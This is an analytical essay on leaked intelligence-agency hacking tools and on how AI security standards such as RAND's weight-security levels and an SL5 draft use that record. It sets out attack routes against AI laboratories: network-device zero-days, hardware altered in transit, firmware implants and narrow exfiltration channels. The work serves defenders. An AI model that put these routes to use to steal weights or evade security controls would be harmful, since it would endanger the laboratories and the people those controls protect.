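The obstacle was public-key encryption. The back door contained a public key and would act only for someone who had the matching private key, which nobody can feasibly work out from the public one. The researchers found the private key, together with the program that used it, in the archive that the Shadow Brokers unlocked in April 2017. They set up the back door on their own machines, ran the leaked program, and gained control.

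Keys of this kind can't match by accident, whereas build dates can, even if it's unlikely. So whoever made the back door also made the files that the Shadow Brokers published, or worked with the people who did. Anyone who has both the sample and the archive can repeat the test.

The rest of Pangu Lab's case is weaker. To link the archive to the NSA, the company relied on the 16-character SECONDDATE string, which The Intercept had already published in 2016, and it wrongly placed the manual containing that string in the ANT catalogue. Its widely repeated figure of 287 targets in 45 countries comes from a list in the leaked files of potential victims of three related tools. Pangu Lab did not itself find Bvp47 on those machines. iTnews' *Chinese researchers attribute 'top-tier' backdoor to NSA Equation Group* reported that Western researchers doubted the findings and that the cryptographer Matthew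 Green called the report confusing. The report is confusing, but that does not affect its key test.

Traces of the Bvp47 back door were public for years before Pangu Lab published its findings. In October, Fortune (2016) listed Stoicsurgeon and Dewdrop, which turned out to be a component of Bvp47, among the tools named in a Shadow Brokers release "about which little is known". According to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, a Bvp47 sample had been on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with dozens of antivirus programs, since late 2013, and only one of those programs flagged it before Pangu Lab published. One reason may be that operators activated the back door with a signal hidden in the first packet of a connection, which network monitoring equipment generally doesn't inspect.

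### fast16, a name without a tool

The Shadow Brokers' files also included a list of other people's malware. NSA operators used it to recognise drivers (programs that run deep inside Windows) that they might find on a target's machine. Some entries marked a driver as friendly, and others were instructions to pull back. The entry for a driver called fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

The public did not learn what fast16 was until April 2026, nine years after the list came out. SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) explains how researchers at the American security company SentinelOne found it. They were searching old malware collections for early programs that embedded the scripting language Lua. One such program, built in August 2005, contained a file path ending in "fast16", which led them to the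 driver.

fast16 neither stole nor deleted anything. When a computer loaded certain engineering programs from its disk, the driver altered their code so that their calculations came out slightly wrong. The program that carried it also copied itself to other machines on the network, so an engineer who checked a result on the next computer would get the same wrong answer. The researchers turned the driver's 101 rules into search patterns and ran them against software of the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The best candidates were three simulation packages, one of which, LS-DYNA, appears in public reports about Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research.

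The fast16 malware is certainly real. Only its name links it to the leaked list, which contains no code to compare, but the name is distinctive and I think the match is probably right. It is much less clear who wrote the malware. The NSA's list covered tools from several countries, so an entry on it does not show that a tool is American, and SentinelLABS names no state. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored, probably American, and deployed against Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026), an independent analysis of the same driver, describes Iran only as a plausible target. No victim is publicly known.

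*A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats SentinelOne's publication as part of an American campaign to impress rivals. Whether or not that is fair, others can examine the sample for themselves, as Reversemode did.

For nine years, anyone could read the name of a sabotage tool in the leaked files without learning what it did. The files contain many other unexplained names.

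### Stuxnet

Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, three years before the first of the leaks, so the leaks could not have given advance warning of it. They could still have contained the part of Stuxnet that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, but none did. The New York Times, citing officials, attributed the operation to the United States and Israel in 2012.

The closest link comes from malware found in the field. Kaspersky identified a 2008 Equation Group worm, which it named Fanny, that used two zero-days before Stuxnet did. Fanny was apparently meant mainly to map air-gapped networks. It carried data and commands across the gap on USB sticks, as the CIA's Brutal Kangaroo later did. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or working closely together. Some of the first machines Stuxnet infected also seem to have already had Equation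 Group malware.

The gap between fast16 and Stuxnet may be two years or less. SentinelLABS dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, counting from the versions discovered in 2010, but Symantec later found that an early version of Stuxnet was circulating by 2007.

Stuxnet and fast16 both required their developers to know a particular target extremely well. Stuxnet's developers knew how one plant had arranged its centrifuges, and fast16's knew which engineering programs their target used, down to the compiler that had produced them. The leaks consist mostly of tools that operators could use on many targets, and they contain almost no custom work for a single very important target.

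### Crypto AG

The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company then sold governments machines whose encryption the agencies could break. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. More than 120 countries had been customers.

The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged some of Crypto AG's machines, but the company's ownership stayed hidden until February 2020, half a century after the purchase. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF then published an account based on a leaked classified CIA history. Nothing published from Snowden's files, the Shadow Brokers' archives or Vault 7 had revealed the ownership.

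There was little reason it should have. An agency needs no exploit or implant to spy through a company it owns, so the operation leaves nothing on a hacker's laptop or a developer's server, and a member of a hacking unit would have had no need to know about it. Anyone who judges a state by its leaked hacking tools will miss whatever it gets by owning a supplier, as Israel apparently owned the supplier of Hezbollah's pagers.

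### Operation Triangulation

In 2023, Kaspersky discovered a hacking campaign, Operation Triangulation, on its own employees' iPhones. The campaign had run for four years and infected dozens and possibly thousands of phones, according to Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024). The attackers sent an iMessage that required no action from the recipient, and they combined four zero-days. One of these used an iPhone hardware feature unknown to outsiders to bypass a protection meant to hold even after an intruder had reached the kernel.

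The CIA's leaked phone lists contain nothing as complete. They stop in early 2016, about three years before the campaign began. It is impossible to say how much of the difference in completeness is due to progress and how much to gaps in the lists.

Kaspersky could not say who was responsible for the iPhone attack. Russian officials blamed the NSA but offered no evidence, as BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* noted. Two later reports make a Western origin more likely. Kaspersky (2026) traced the kernel exploits in the Coruna kit to the same author. The kit also checks for the test version of iOS in which Apple fixed the flaws Kaspersky had reported. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed Coruna "at least in part".

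If both links are right, the people behind Triangulation's exploits may have worked for Trenchant or supplied it. The first link is based on code that Kaspersky analysed, and the second on the accounts of two anonymous people. The words "in part" in the second also mean that the shared exploits could have come from somewhere else.

### What a leaker can reach

Leaks contain only what the leaker could get at, so if an agency protects its best tools better than the others, the tools that leak will, on average, be the less capable ones. The clearest case is the CIA's "Gold" folder of finished tools, which Schulte apparently could not take. The publisher may also release only part of what it receives. The CIA assessed that WikiLeaks held all of the source code from the developers' working store but had published only some of it, according to AppleInsider's *CIA's woefully lax security allowed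 the Vault 7 data breach*. Three weeks after the task force finished its report, WikiLeaks released HIVE's source code, as emptywheel's *The Other Things the Press Missed by Ignoring the Schulte Prosecution* (2020) points out, so part of the CIA's account was soon out of date.

The public also usually hears of a theft only when the thief wants an audience. Peter Williams wanted money, and his buyer had good reason to keep quiet. APT31 used its copy of the NSA's EpMe exploit for years without disclosing it. If the Shadow Brokers had also kept quiet, the public would have known of ETERNALBLUE only as an unexplained Microsoft patch, if at all.

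These gaps don't prove that a hidden generation of far better tools exists. Kaspersky wrote in 2015 that the ability to rewrite hard-drive firmware exceeded anything its researchers had seen, yet ANT had listed the same ability in an ordinary catalogue sheet with a unit cost of $0. Some of the material within a leaker's reach was evidently close to the best the agency had. The known items missing from the leaks are more specific, such as sabotage code for a single target or a secretly owned company. Operation Triangulation is harder to place because it came after the leaks ended.

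### What a publisher chooses

Editors and activists prefer to publish remarkable material. Of the tools in Vault 7, the one that turned televisions into listening devices got the most press attention, while Fluxwire, which Symantec found on victims' computers, got almost none. Der Spiegel published an NSA catalogue of spying tools, not the agency's routine help desk emails. Even a careful newspaper with thousands of documents and limited space will skip a page about an operator trying an old password.

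Yet the malware found in the field often relied on ordinary methods. Although fast16 was subtle, it spread through shared folders with default or weak administrator passwords. The Equation Group infected people's computers through web forums and advertisements on popular Middle Eastern websites, and Kaspersky's product blocked several of those attacks. Longhorn sent a Word document, though it contained a zero-day exploit.

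The two kinds of selection don't cancel out, because they distort the answers to different questions. Leakers can't reach everything, so outsiders underestimate the most a state could do to its highest-priority target. Outsiders also overestimate how often states use exotic methods, because of what publishers prefer to release.

The second distortion also affects comparisons between countries. i-Soon's files went onto GitHub in bulk, including the pay disputes and gossip, whereas journalists looking for the best stories selected most of what the public has read of the NSA's files. Editing therefore explains some of the apparent gap between the two. It can't explain all of it, because the Shadow Brokers published working tools far more capable than anything in i-Soon's files.

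## How AI security standards use the leaks

People who write security standards for AI companies have to turn this uneven record into a list of attacks worth defending against. Later work builds on the list in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on the leaks in about half a dozen places, mostly through press reports, and leaves out some of the best documents.

### How an attack got onto RAND's list

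RAND's researchers collected possible attack vectors from published work and from the experts they interviewed. For each one, they looked for evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real digital system. A vector could join the final list of 38 in any of three ways:

- The researchers found evidence of successful use.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work. Several of the AI-specific vectors got in this way.
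- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although no public evidence existed. This applied to a small number of advanced methods that some states use.

According to RAND, real attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 attack vectors on its list. Its example of a "military takeover" is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country. For the few vectors without a direct example, RAND gave a similar one. Outsiders cannot check a vector based on testimony, but listing an unnecessary vector usually does a defender less harm than leaving out a necessary one.

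### What a feasibility score measures

RAND then scored how feasible each vector is for each of its five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score roughly estimates how likely a single operation by an attacker of that class is to succeed in the real world. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he needs other methods to obtain them. Running code on an employee's device that has no useful permissions does not count.

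RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. For attacks on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, it assumed that the victim had that defence. An AI company with a strong security team therefore can't use the scores as the odds that an attack on it would succeed.

Even SL1 would have stopped some of the leaked tools once they were public. A company at that level installs updates on its devices within two weeks of release, or within a month in difficult cases. That would have been enough against WannaCry, which struck about two months after Microsoft patched the flaw that ETERNALBLUE exploits. Updates could not have protected anyone from ETERNALBLUE before that patch existed.

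Scores also depend on whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk. A state could storm a foreign data centre more easily than it could do many other things on the list, but it would have good reasons not to.

RAND warns that many attempts have a better chance than one. If each of n independent operations succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 88 per cent. The example favours the attacker because it leaves out the possibility that a defender notices a failed attempt and fixes the weakness before the next one.

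To produce the scores, RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them tentative results and then brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they disagreed with. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average.

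RAND also disregarded any estimate that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had carried it out several times. This rule is sensible, but in practice it mostly raises scores, because one documented success can refute a low score and the failed secret operations that could refute a high one rarely leave a public record.

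The scores helped determine which protections belong at each security level. A measure against a vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company preparing only for criminals and disgruntled employees can leave out protections against them. Evidence about states matters most for these eight, because ordinary crime provides no examples.

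### Where the leaks appear

| Leaked evidence | Where RAND uses it | What RAND takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| ETERNALBLUE | Individual zero-days | The NSA reportedly had the exploit for years before the public knew of it |
| Vault 7 | Individual zero-days | The CIA had zero-days for phones, computers, routers and browsers |
| The EpMe exploit | Access to zero-days at scale | Chinese hackers obtained NSA vulnerabilities years before anyone reported them |
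| Snowden's documents | Deliberate back doors | The NSA had mixed success in planting them |
| The 231 operations of 2011 | The scale of state hacking | Leading states hack on a massive scale |

Some of these entries overstate what the leaks show. RAND's source for Vault 7 is a Washington Post article from 7 March 2017, the day WikiLeaks released the first files, which it cites for the claim that the CIA's zero-days gave the agency "sprawling access" at the time of the leak. The claim is well supported for Cisco switches, since Cisco found an unpatched flaw by reading the files. It is much less certain for phones, because the leaked lists of phone exploits stopped in early 2016 and included exploits for old software.

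RAND also writes that Chinese hackers acquired and used EpMe at least four years before its discovery. The Chinese copy was about two and a half years old when Microsoft patched the flaw, and the four-year figure fits the NSA's original instead. The mistake doesn't affect the main point, that a rival state had the exploit long before the vendor knew of the flaw.

The figures for scale have a similar problem. Besides the 231 operations, RAND reports that American agencies planned to place "millions" of implants, but the leaked budgets provided for far fewer. RAND's figures for other countries come from public statements and press reports. The FBI's director implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations.

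The entry on zero-days at scale matters most for defenders. RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of threat from one with two. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop someone with a couple of exploits, but someone with dozens can break each layer in turn. RAND supports this with China's rule on reporting flaws, the EpMe case and the American process for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

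None of these shows an agency using dozens of zero-days at once, and EpMe is a single exploit. The Shadow Brokers' files contained five Windows zero-days from around 2013, which is closer to what RAND describes but still far short of 50. Ablon and Bogart's study of a private collection of more than 200 exploits offered better evidence, but RAND cites it for other points, including the median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it.

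RAND also uses the leaks as evidence about defence. It names American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The CIA is a poor example of heavy investment, at least on the badly protected network that Schulte stole from.

### The hardware documents RAND did not use

RAND's examples include neither the ANT catalogue nor the NSA's account of interdiction. For attacks through an organisation's suppliers, RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA secretly owned, and SolarWinds, an American software company through which hackers reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments. It also cites an allegation, similar to the unproven Supermicro story, that Chinese attacks on the hardware supply chain provided access to the servers of leading American companies.

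RAND's rules may explain why the catalogue is missing, because most of its sheets describe tools without showing that anybody used them. The rules don't explain why interdiction is missing too, since the NSA's own article shows the method in use. That article is stronger evidence of hardware tampering than the allegation RAND chose.

The omission matters for RAND's SL5 measures, which include buying hardware only from an extremely reliable source or developing it internally. A reliable source is a good defence against a supplier like Crypto AG, but it does little against interdiction, in which the attacker alters an honest company's product after it leaves the factory.

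The catalogue does seem to have influenced RAND indirectly. To show that some attacks are more accessible than many security experts realise, RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. One of its sources on such cables is a 2015 Ars Technica article, "Playing NSA, Hardware Hackers Build USB Cable That Can Attack", apparently about the NSA Playset. The cable fits easily within the budget of an OC1 operation, the lowest class, but ANT's altered plugs did not.

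RAND has better evidence on air gaps than the leaks could have supplied. The Slovak security company ESET identified 17 sets of malware that had used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected state involvement in all of them. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone plugged in the drive. These tools qualify as "confirmed" because outsiders found them in the field, while the CIA's Brutal Kangaroo remains only "described".

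One expert cited by RAND described Secret and Top Secret networks that automatically test whether they can reach the internet. Unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year. An attacker who already has malware inside such a network could wait for one of these mistakes.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking through software flaws and stolen passwords, but their views varied widely on supply chains, physical access, human spies and ways of reaching isolated data. They also disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. RAND reports especially different opinions on zero-days at scale and on side-channel attacks, which extract information from a machine's electricity use, radio emissions, sound or timing.

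Many experts thought it infeasible to steal a whole model through a side channel. The argument is about quantity. Suppose an attacker can pick up one bit per second. The largest version of Llama 3.1, at 810 gigabytes, would take

810 × 10⁹ × 8 bits ÷ 1 bit per second ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² seconds

or about 205,000 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes. Someone who had already copied the encrypted weights could then read them. RAND therefore counts side channels as useful for stealing keys, even if they are useless for stealing the weights directly.

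Leaked documents could have informed some of these disagreements. The catalogue's RAGEMASTER, which let an operator read a screen by radar, is at least relevant to side channels, and the Syrian operation is direct evidence about supply chains. The leaks would have settled little about zero-days at scale, and they could not have helped with the AI-specific vectors. Most experts agreed that nobody knew much about those vectors. For example, their assessments of extracting a model's weights through its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

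Besides the bias in detected break-ins, RAND gives several reasons its assessment may be too low. There are probably attack vectors that security experts don't know about, and new ones will appear. States have also kept methods secret for a long time. By 1974, IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which the NSA already knew about. Academic researchers didn't publish it until the late 1980s.

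The scores also assume that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal the weights without being noticed. This leaves out the case for which the leaks are the most direct evidence, an American agency acting against an American company. A company would have a much harder time protecting its weights if its own government were willing to use its powers against it.

### The SL5 draft

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues drafted requirements for RAND's highest security level. They adopted RAND's description of an OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They cite RAND but none of the three leaks. However, they thank contributors including Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director who had earlier run TAO, so some of the draft's knowledge of state hacking may come from people who did it.

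The draft covers measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips. It centres on an air-gapped network for developing and training models and using them internally. Smaller isolated areas inside this network, called "Weight Enclaves", hold the most sensitive weights. A model that customers use over the internet would have to run elsewhere.

The table matches some of the controls to the leaked capabilities they would answer. The matches are inferences from what each control does.

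| Leaked capability | Control in the draft |
|---|---|
| Intercepted deliveries, as in Syria | Inspection of critical hardware before first use, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests |
| Firmware implants such as IRATEMONK | AI chips that reject any firmware their manufacturer has not signed |
| Weakened encryption, as in Juniper's devices | Two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, on every link between sites |
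| Exploits that run an intruder's code, such as ETERNALBLUE | Only tested, signed and approved code runs in a Weight Enclave |
| Hidden radios such as COTTONMOUTH-I | Radio shielding around rooms and racks, and no wireless devices |
| Copying by an insider, as at the CIA | Two authorised people present at all times, and a physical limit on outgoing data |

**Supply chain.** X-rays might reveal an extra radio circuit inside a server, but they wouldn't show altered firmware. Under the draft, companies would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for finding faults that affect a whole batch, but poorly for finding a few chips altered in transit. If an attacker has altered one chip in a delivery of 1,000 and the company tests 50 at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of testing the altered chip, and the tests might still miss the change.

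**Tamper protection.** Thiergart and colleagues want chips to detect physical tampering and perhaps erase their secrets in response. The chips would also check signatures on their firmware, even if an intruder fully controlled the rest of the computer. This addresses the basic technique of ANT's firmware implants, but the draft's detailed requirements apply to AI chips. It leaves servers and other equipment, which ANT targeted, largely to existing government standards. A signature also proves only that the manufacturer approved the firmware. The Juniper intruder changed the source code from which the company built its official releases, so the altered version would have carried the company's own signature.

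**Paired encryptors.** The pairing rule follows an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". With two devices from different makers, an attacker who can break one must still break the other. In Juniper's case, the intruder would have decrypted the outer layer and found a second one. The protection is much weaker if both makers rely on the same flawed standard, as they could have with Dual_EC_DRBG, which was part of an American government standard. The draft requires different suppliers, which addresses faults in one company's product, but not different algorithms. It lists as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state, even with several encryptors in series.

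**Code execution.** Allowing only approved programs to run would block many of the modules that DANDERSPRITZ loaded after a break-in. It would be less effective against ETERNALBLUE, which exploited a flaw in a legitimate part of Windows and ran inside it without starting a new program. An enclave's air gap and small amount of software would do more to stop that kind of attack because they leave attackers fewer flaws to reach. Thiergart and colleagues recognise a related problem for AI chips, in which an attacker combines approved operations to smuggle data out. They say current products cannot prevent this.

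The case for the shielding is stronger. The draft calls for racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. That would make it very hard for signals from a hidden transmitter like ANT's to reach a receiver outside the room. RAND cites two demonstrations in which researchers made a computer's memory and its disk cables transmit data by radio. These used 2.4 and 6 gigahertz respectively, both well within the shielded range.

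Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. The draft lets each company choose the limit. At one megabit per second, copying out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 would take 75 days, and at a tenth of that speed it would take more than two years. The thief would have to use the full permitted speed throughout without anyone noticing. Such limits were among the most heatedly debated measures in RAND's interviews. Some experts thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

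A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the door, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant. To prevent that, the draft relies on its two-person rule and strict vetting, but it acknowledges that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. The limit also creates a new use for portable storage, because transfers too large for the network must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Brutal Kangaroo depended on employees carrying drives between separate networks. Encryption would protect the contents of a stolen drive, but it would not remove malware already on the machine that wrote the data.

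### Secrets that are smaller than weights

A limit on outgoing data can protect a model's weights because they are large, but it doesn't protect the research ideas behind the model. Those ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method to these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They identified 44 attack vectors in nine categories and proposed five security levels for insights.

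RAND describes this framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A company decides which insight it wants to protect and from whom, and the framework gives an estimate of the security that company would need. Most leading AI developers may already follow many of the practices at the lower levels.

Different leaked tools matter for this kind of theft. Weeping Angel and RAGEMASTER would be little use for copying hundreds of gigabytes, but Weeping Angel could capture a meeting and RAGEMASTER a page of notes on a screen. The recorder that prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid in a conference room could also capture a meeting.

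## What the leaks show about an attack on an AI laboratory today

An argument that runs from the leaked tools to the theft of an AI model today needs five premises:

1. An American agency had the necessary capabilities by about 2013.
2. States that have such capabilities keep them or replace them.
3. Other leading states are roughly as capable.
4. An AI laboratory resembles the targets of the leaked tools.
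5. A state would use these capabilities against an AI laboratory.

If each of the five premises were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so weak support for even one of them matters. American laboratories can't skip the comparison between states, but a Chinese or European laboratory worried about the NSA can, because the leaks are direct evidence about that attacker.

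### Old tools and their replacements

For the capabilities that matter most here, the evidence goes beyond sales copy and developers' notes. Cisco confirmed that EXTRABACON used a flaw it hadn't known about, Kaspersky recovered modules that rewrite hard-drive firmware, and the NSA named the Syrian customer in its own account of interdiction. Much of the leaked material is only sales copy or notes, and for Weeping Angel or COTTONMOUTH-I it may show only what an office hoped to supply. The confirmed cases come from separate operations, so they are weaker evidence of how well an agency could combine the methods against one well-defended company.

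It is less clear whether states still have such capabilities, because vendors have long since patched most of the flaws in the leaked files and some products have become much harder to attack. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days attackers used in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022.

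Attackers moved to other products instead of giving up. Google's threat researchers counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google counts any flaw that attackers used before a public patch existed, even if the vendor already knew about it. Of the 90, 43 were in products made for businesses, the highest number yet. The totals include only detected attacks, and Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding, which may explain part of the fall in browser attacks. Operation Triangulation, which used four iPhone zero-days, shows that somebody could still build a first-rate exploit chain years after the leaks.

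There is less evidence of hardware tampering. The clearest case since 2013 of a state altering equipment before delivery is Israel's pager operation. A state that could open parcels in 2010 can presumably still do so, but it needs a new implant for every new model of server.

### Rivals

The files from i-Soon and other contractors suggest that America's rivals are well behind where the NSA was in 2013, though the most capable hackers are the least likely to appear in such leaks. Counts of detected attacks are a better guide to what rivals can do. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least 10 of the zero-days used in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, more than to any other state's hackers. The Chinese count was five in 2024 and 12 in 2023. North Korea's was five in 2024 and zero in 2025.

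Besides zero-days, the NSA had sensors on major internet routes and allies who shared exploits. There is little public evidence that China has the equivalent of either, but it makes a lot of the world's hardware. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy research organisation IAPS, notes that AI data centres depend on some Chinese-made components. The NSA had to divert parcels to tamper with hardware, whereas Chinese agencies could in principle alter a product at the factory, although nobody has proved a case like the one Bloomberg alleged at Supermicro.

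The premise is therefore reasonable for China. It is plausible for Russia, whose hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine, and poorly supported for Iran and North Korea.

### The target and the motive

The NSA's known victims included state telephone companies and firms that handled bank payments, and some of them used old equipment. An AI laboratory has specialist security staff and often keeps its models in data centres run by large cloud companies, which also have strong security teams. A tool that worked on a phone company in 2010 might fail against such a laboratory.

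But the laboratories have weaknesses of their own. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, writes that their codebases can run to billions of lines. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also concluded that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that reached a similar conclusion about data centres and laboratories. Some companies have not claimed that they could stop such an operation. Anthropic, for example, described the protections it adopted in May 2025 as securing weights against non-state attackers.

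An intruder who reached the network linking the chips in an AI data centre would also meet fewer checks than on an ordinary office network. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, argues that existing security standards still apply but that these chip networks have no points where a defender can inspect traffic.

Stealing a model's weights is harder than the Syrian operation in one respect. That operation collected call records, which are small and useful even in part, whereas a thief needs nearly all of a model's weights, which fill terabytes.

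The premise about motive has the least evidence. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights. Bribery, placing someone in a job at the laboratory and distillation are all cheaper than an elaborate break-in. A stolen model may also lose its lead within months, and every use of a good exploit risks exposing it.

Even so, states do use strong tools against technology companies. Charrier and colleagues attribute a 2025 campaign with malware called BRICKSTORM to Chinese espionage operators. The intruders took intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new zero-days in the victims' products. Such tools are also modestly priced compared with training a model. According to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a browser zero-day exploit sells for between a few hundred thousand and several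 million dollars, while OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million to train GPT-4.

Stolen models could also become much more valuable. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. A thief could have that laboratory's model develop its own successors, so the theft would be worth more than a few months' lead.

A state would probably try cheap methods such as bribery and phishing first. It would have more reason to use expensive hacking tools if the laboratory became better at stopping those methods.

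### An unknown flaw in a network device

The leaks provide their strongest evidence for attacks through network equipment. The Shadow Brokers' files contained exploits for firewalls from several makers, and the CIA's notes led Cisco to an unpatched flaw in 318 switch models.

Large cloud companies now design many of their own switches and servers, so an attacker can't buy the same models to practise on. But laboratories also have offices, and staff who connect from home through commercial VPN devices. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues at Google counted in 2025, 21 were in security and networking products. At least 14 affected edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher, because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Just over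 half of the zero-days they attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances.

Companies patch faster than they did in 2013, but attackers have also become faster. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that in February 2026 attackers began using a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it by the seventh day. A company that took the two weeks RAND's SL1 allows for installing an ordinary update would have been too slow.

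A flaw of this kind gets the attacker only as far as the edge of the network. If a laboratory keeps its weights on a separate network, the attacker needs further exploits or an administrator's credentials to reach them.

### A server altered in transit

The NSA's interception of equipment bound for Syria shows that this route can work against a real customer. Two changes since then have made it harder.

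One defense is attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of the firmware and software it is running, and another computer checks the statement before sending the chip anything confidential. Attestation would probably expose an implant that replaced the chip's firmware. It would not expose an extra radio soldered to the board, because the radio changes nothing that the chip measures.

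Commercial AI chips offer less protection against physical attack than their security features might suggest. The manufacturers' threat models exclude such attacks, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, but an attacker who intercepts the hardware during shipping has the physical access to carry one out. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking also depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protection can weaken the AI chip's too.

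The other change is the scale of purchases. The Syrian beacon had to reach one telephone company, but an attacker who alters a server for an AI data centre doesn't know which job it will get. Suppose that one server in ten handles the weights he wants and that the operator assigns servers at random. If the attacker alters five, the chance that at least one ends up in the right place is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

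Each extra altered server gives an inspector another chance to find the implant. The attacker's odds improve if the laboratory buys a small, separate batch of servers for its most secret work, because the attacker then knows that every machine in the batch matters. A server may also hold only part of a large model.

Attackers can target equipment other than the servers, and IAPS warns about tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. Buyers are less likely to inspect a cooling unit than a server, and a hidden radio needs only electricity and space.

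### Firmware that survives a reinstallation

The ANT catalogue offered tools that could persist in servers, firewalls and hard drives, and Kaspersky's discovery confirmed that the hard-drive technique worked. Such persistence is still valuable to an attacker because cloud companies often wipe and reinstall servers automatically, which removes ordinary malware.

Signed firmware is now the main defence against implants like IRATEMONK, and a drive that checked signatures correctly would have blocked it. To get past this defence, an attacker would need a flaw in the signature check, the manufacturer's signing key, or the kind of access to source code that the Juniper intruder had.

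An AI server contains network cards, storage drives, power controllers and a small management computer, each with its own firmware, often from a different company, and some are better protected than others. SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs, which examined the security of AI data centres, listed the compromise of firmware and hardware integrity first among ten risks. An implant in the management computer would be especially useful to an attacker, because staff use that computer to control the server even when the main system is off, usually over a separate network.

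The hard part for the attacker comes after installation. Firmware implants can stay for years, but they still have to send something out.

### What fits through a narrow channel

Under an outgoing limit of 1 megabit per second, one terabyte of weights takes

(10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

At a million bits per second, a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send. The table also covers other things a thief might send and a channel a thousand times slower, such as a weak hidden radio might provide.

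| Stolen item | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.26 seconds |
| A few lines of code | 500 bytes | 4 milliseconds | 4 seconds |
| Source code, about 250,000 lines | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 6 days | 16 years |
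| Weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | About 250 years |

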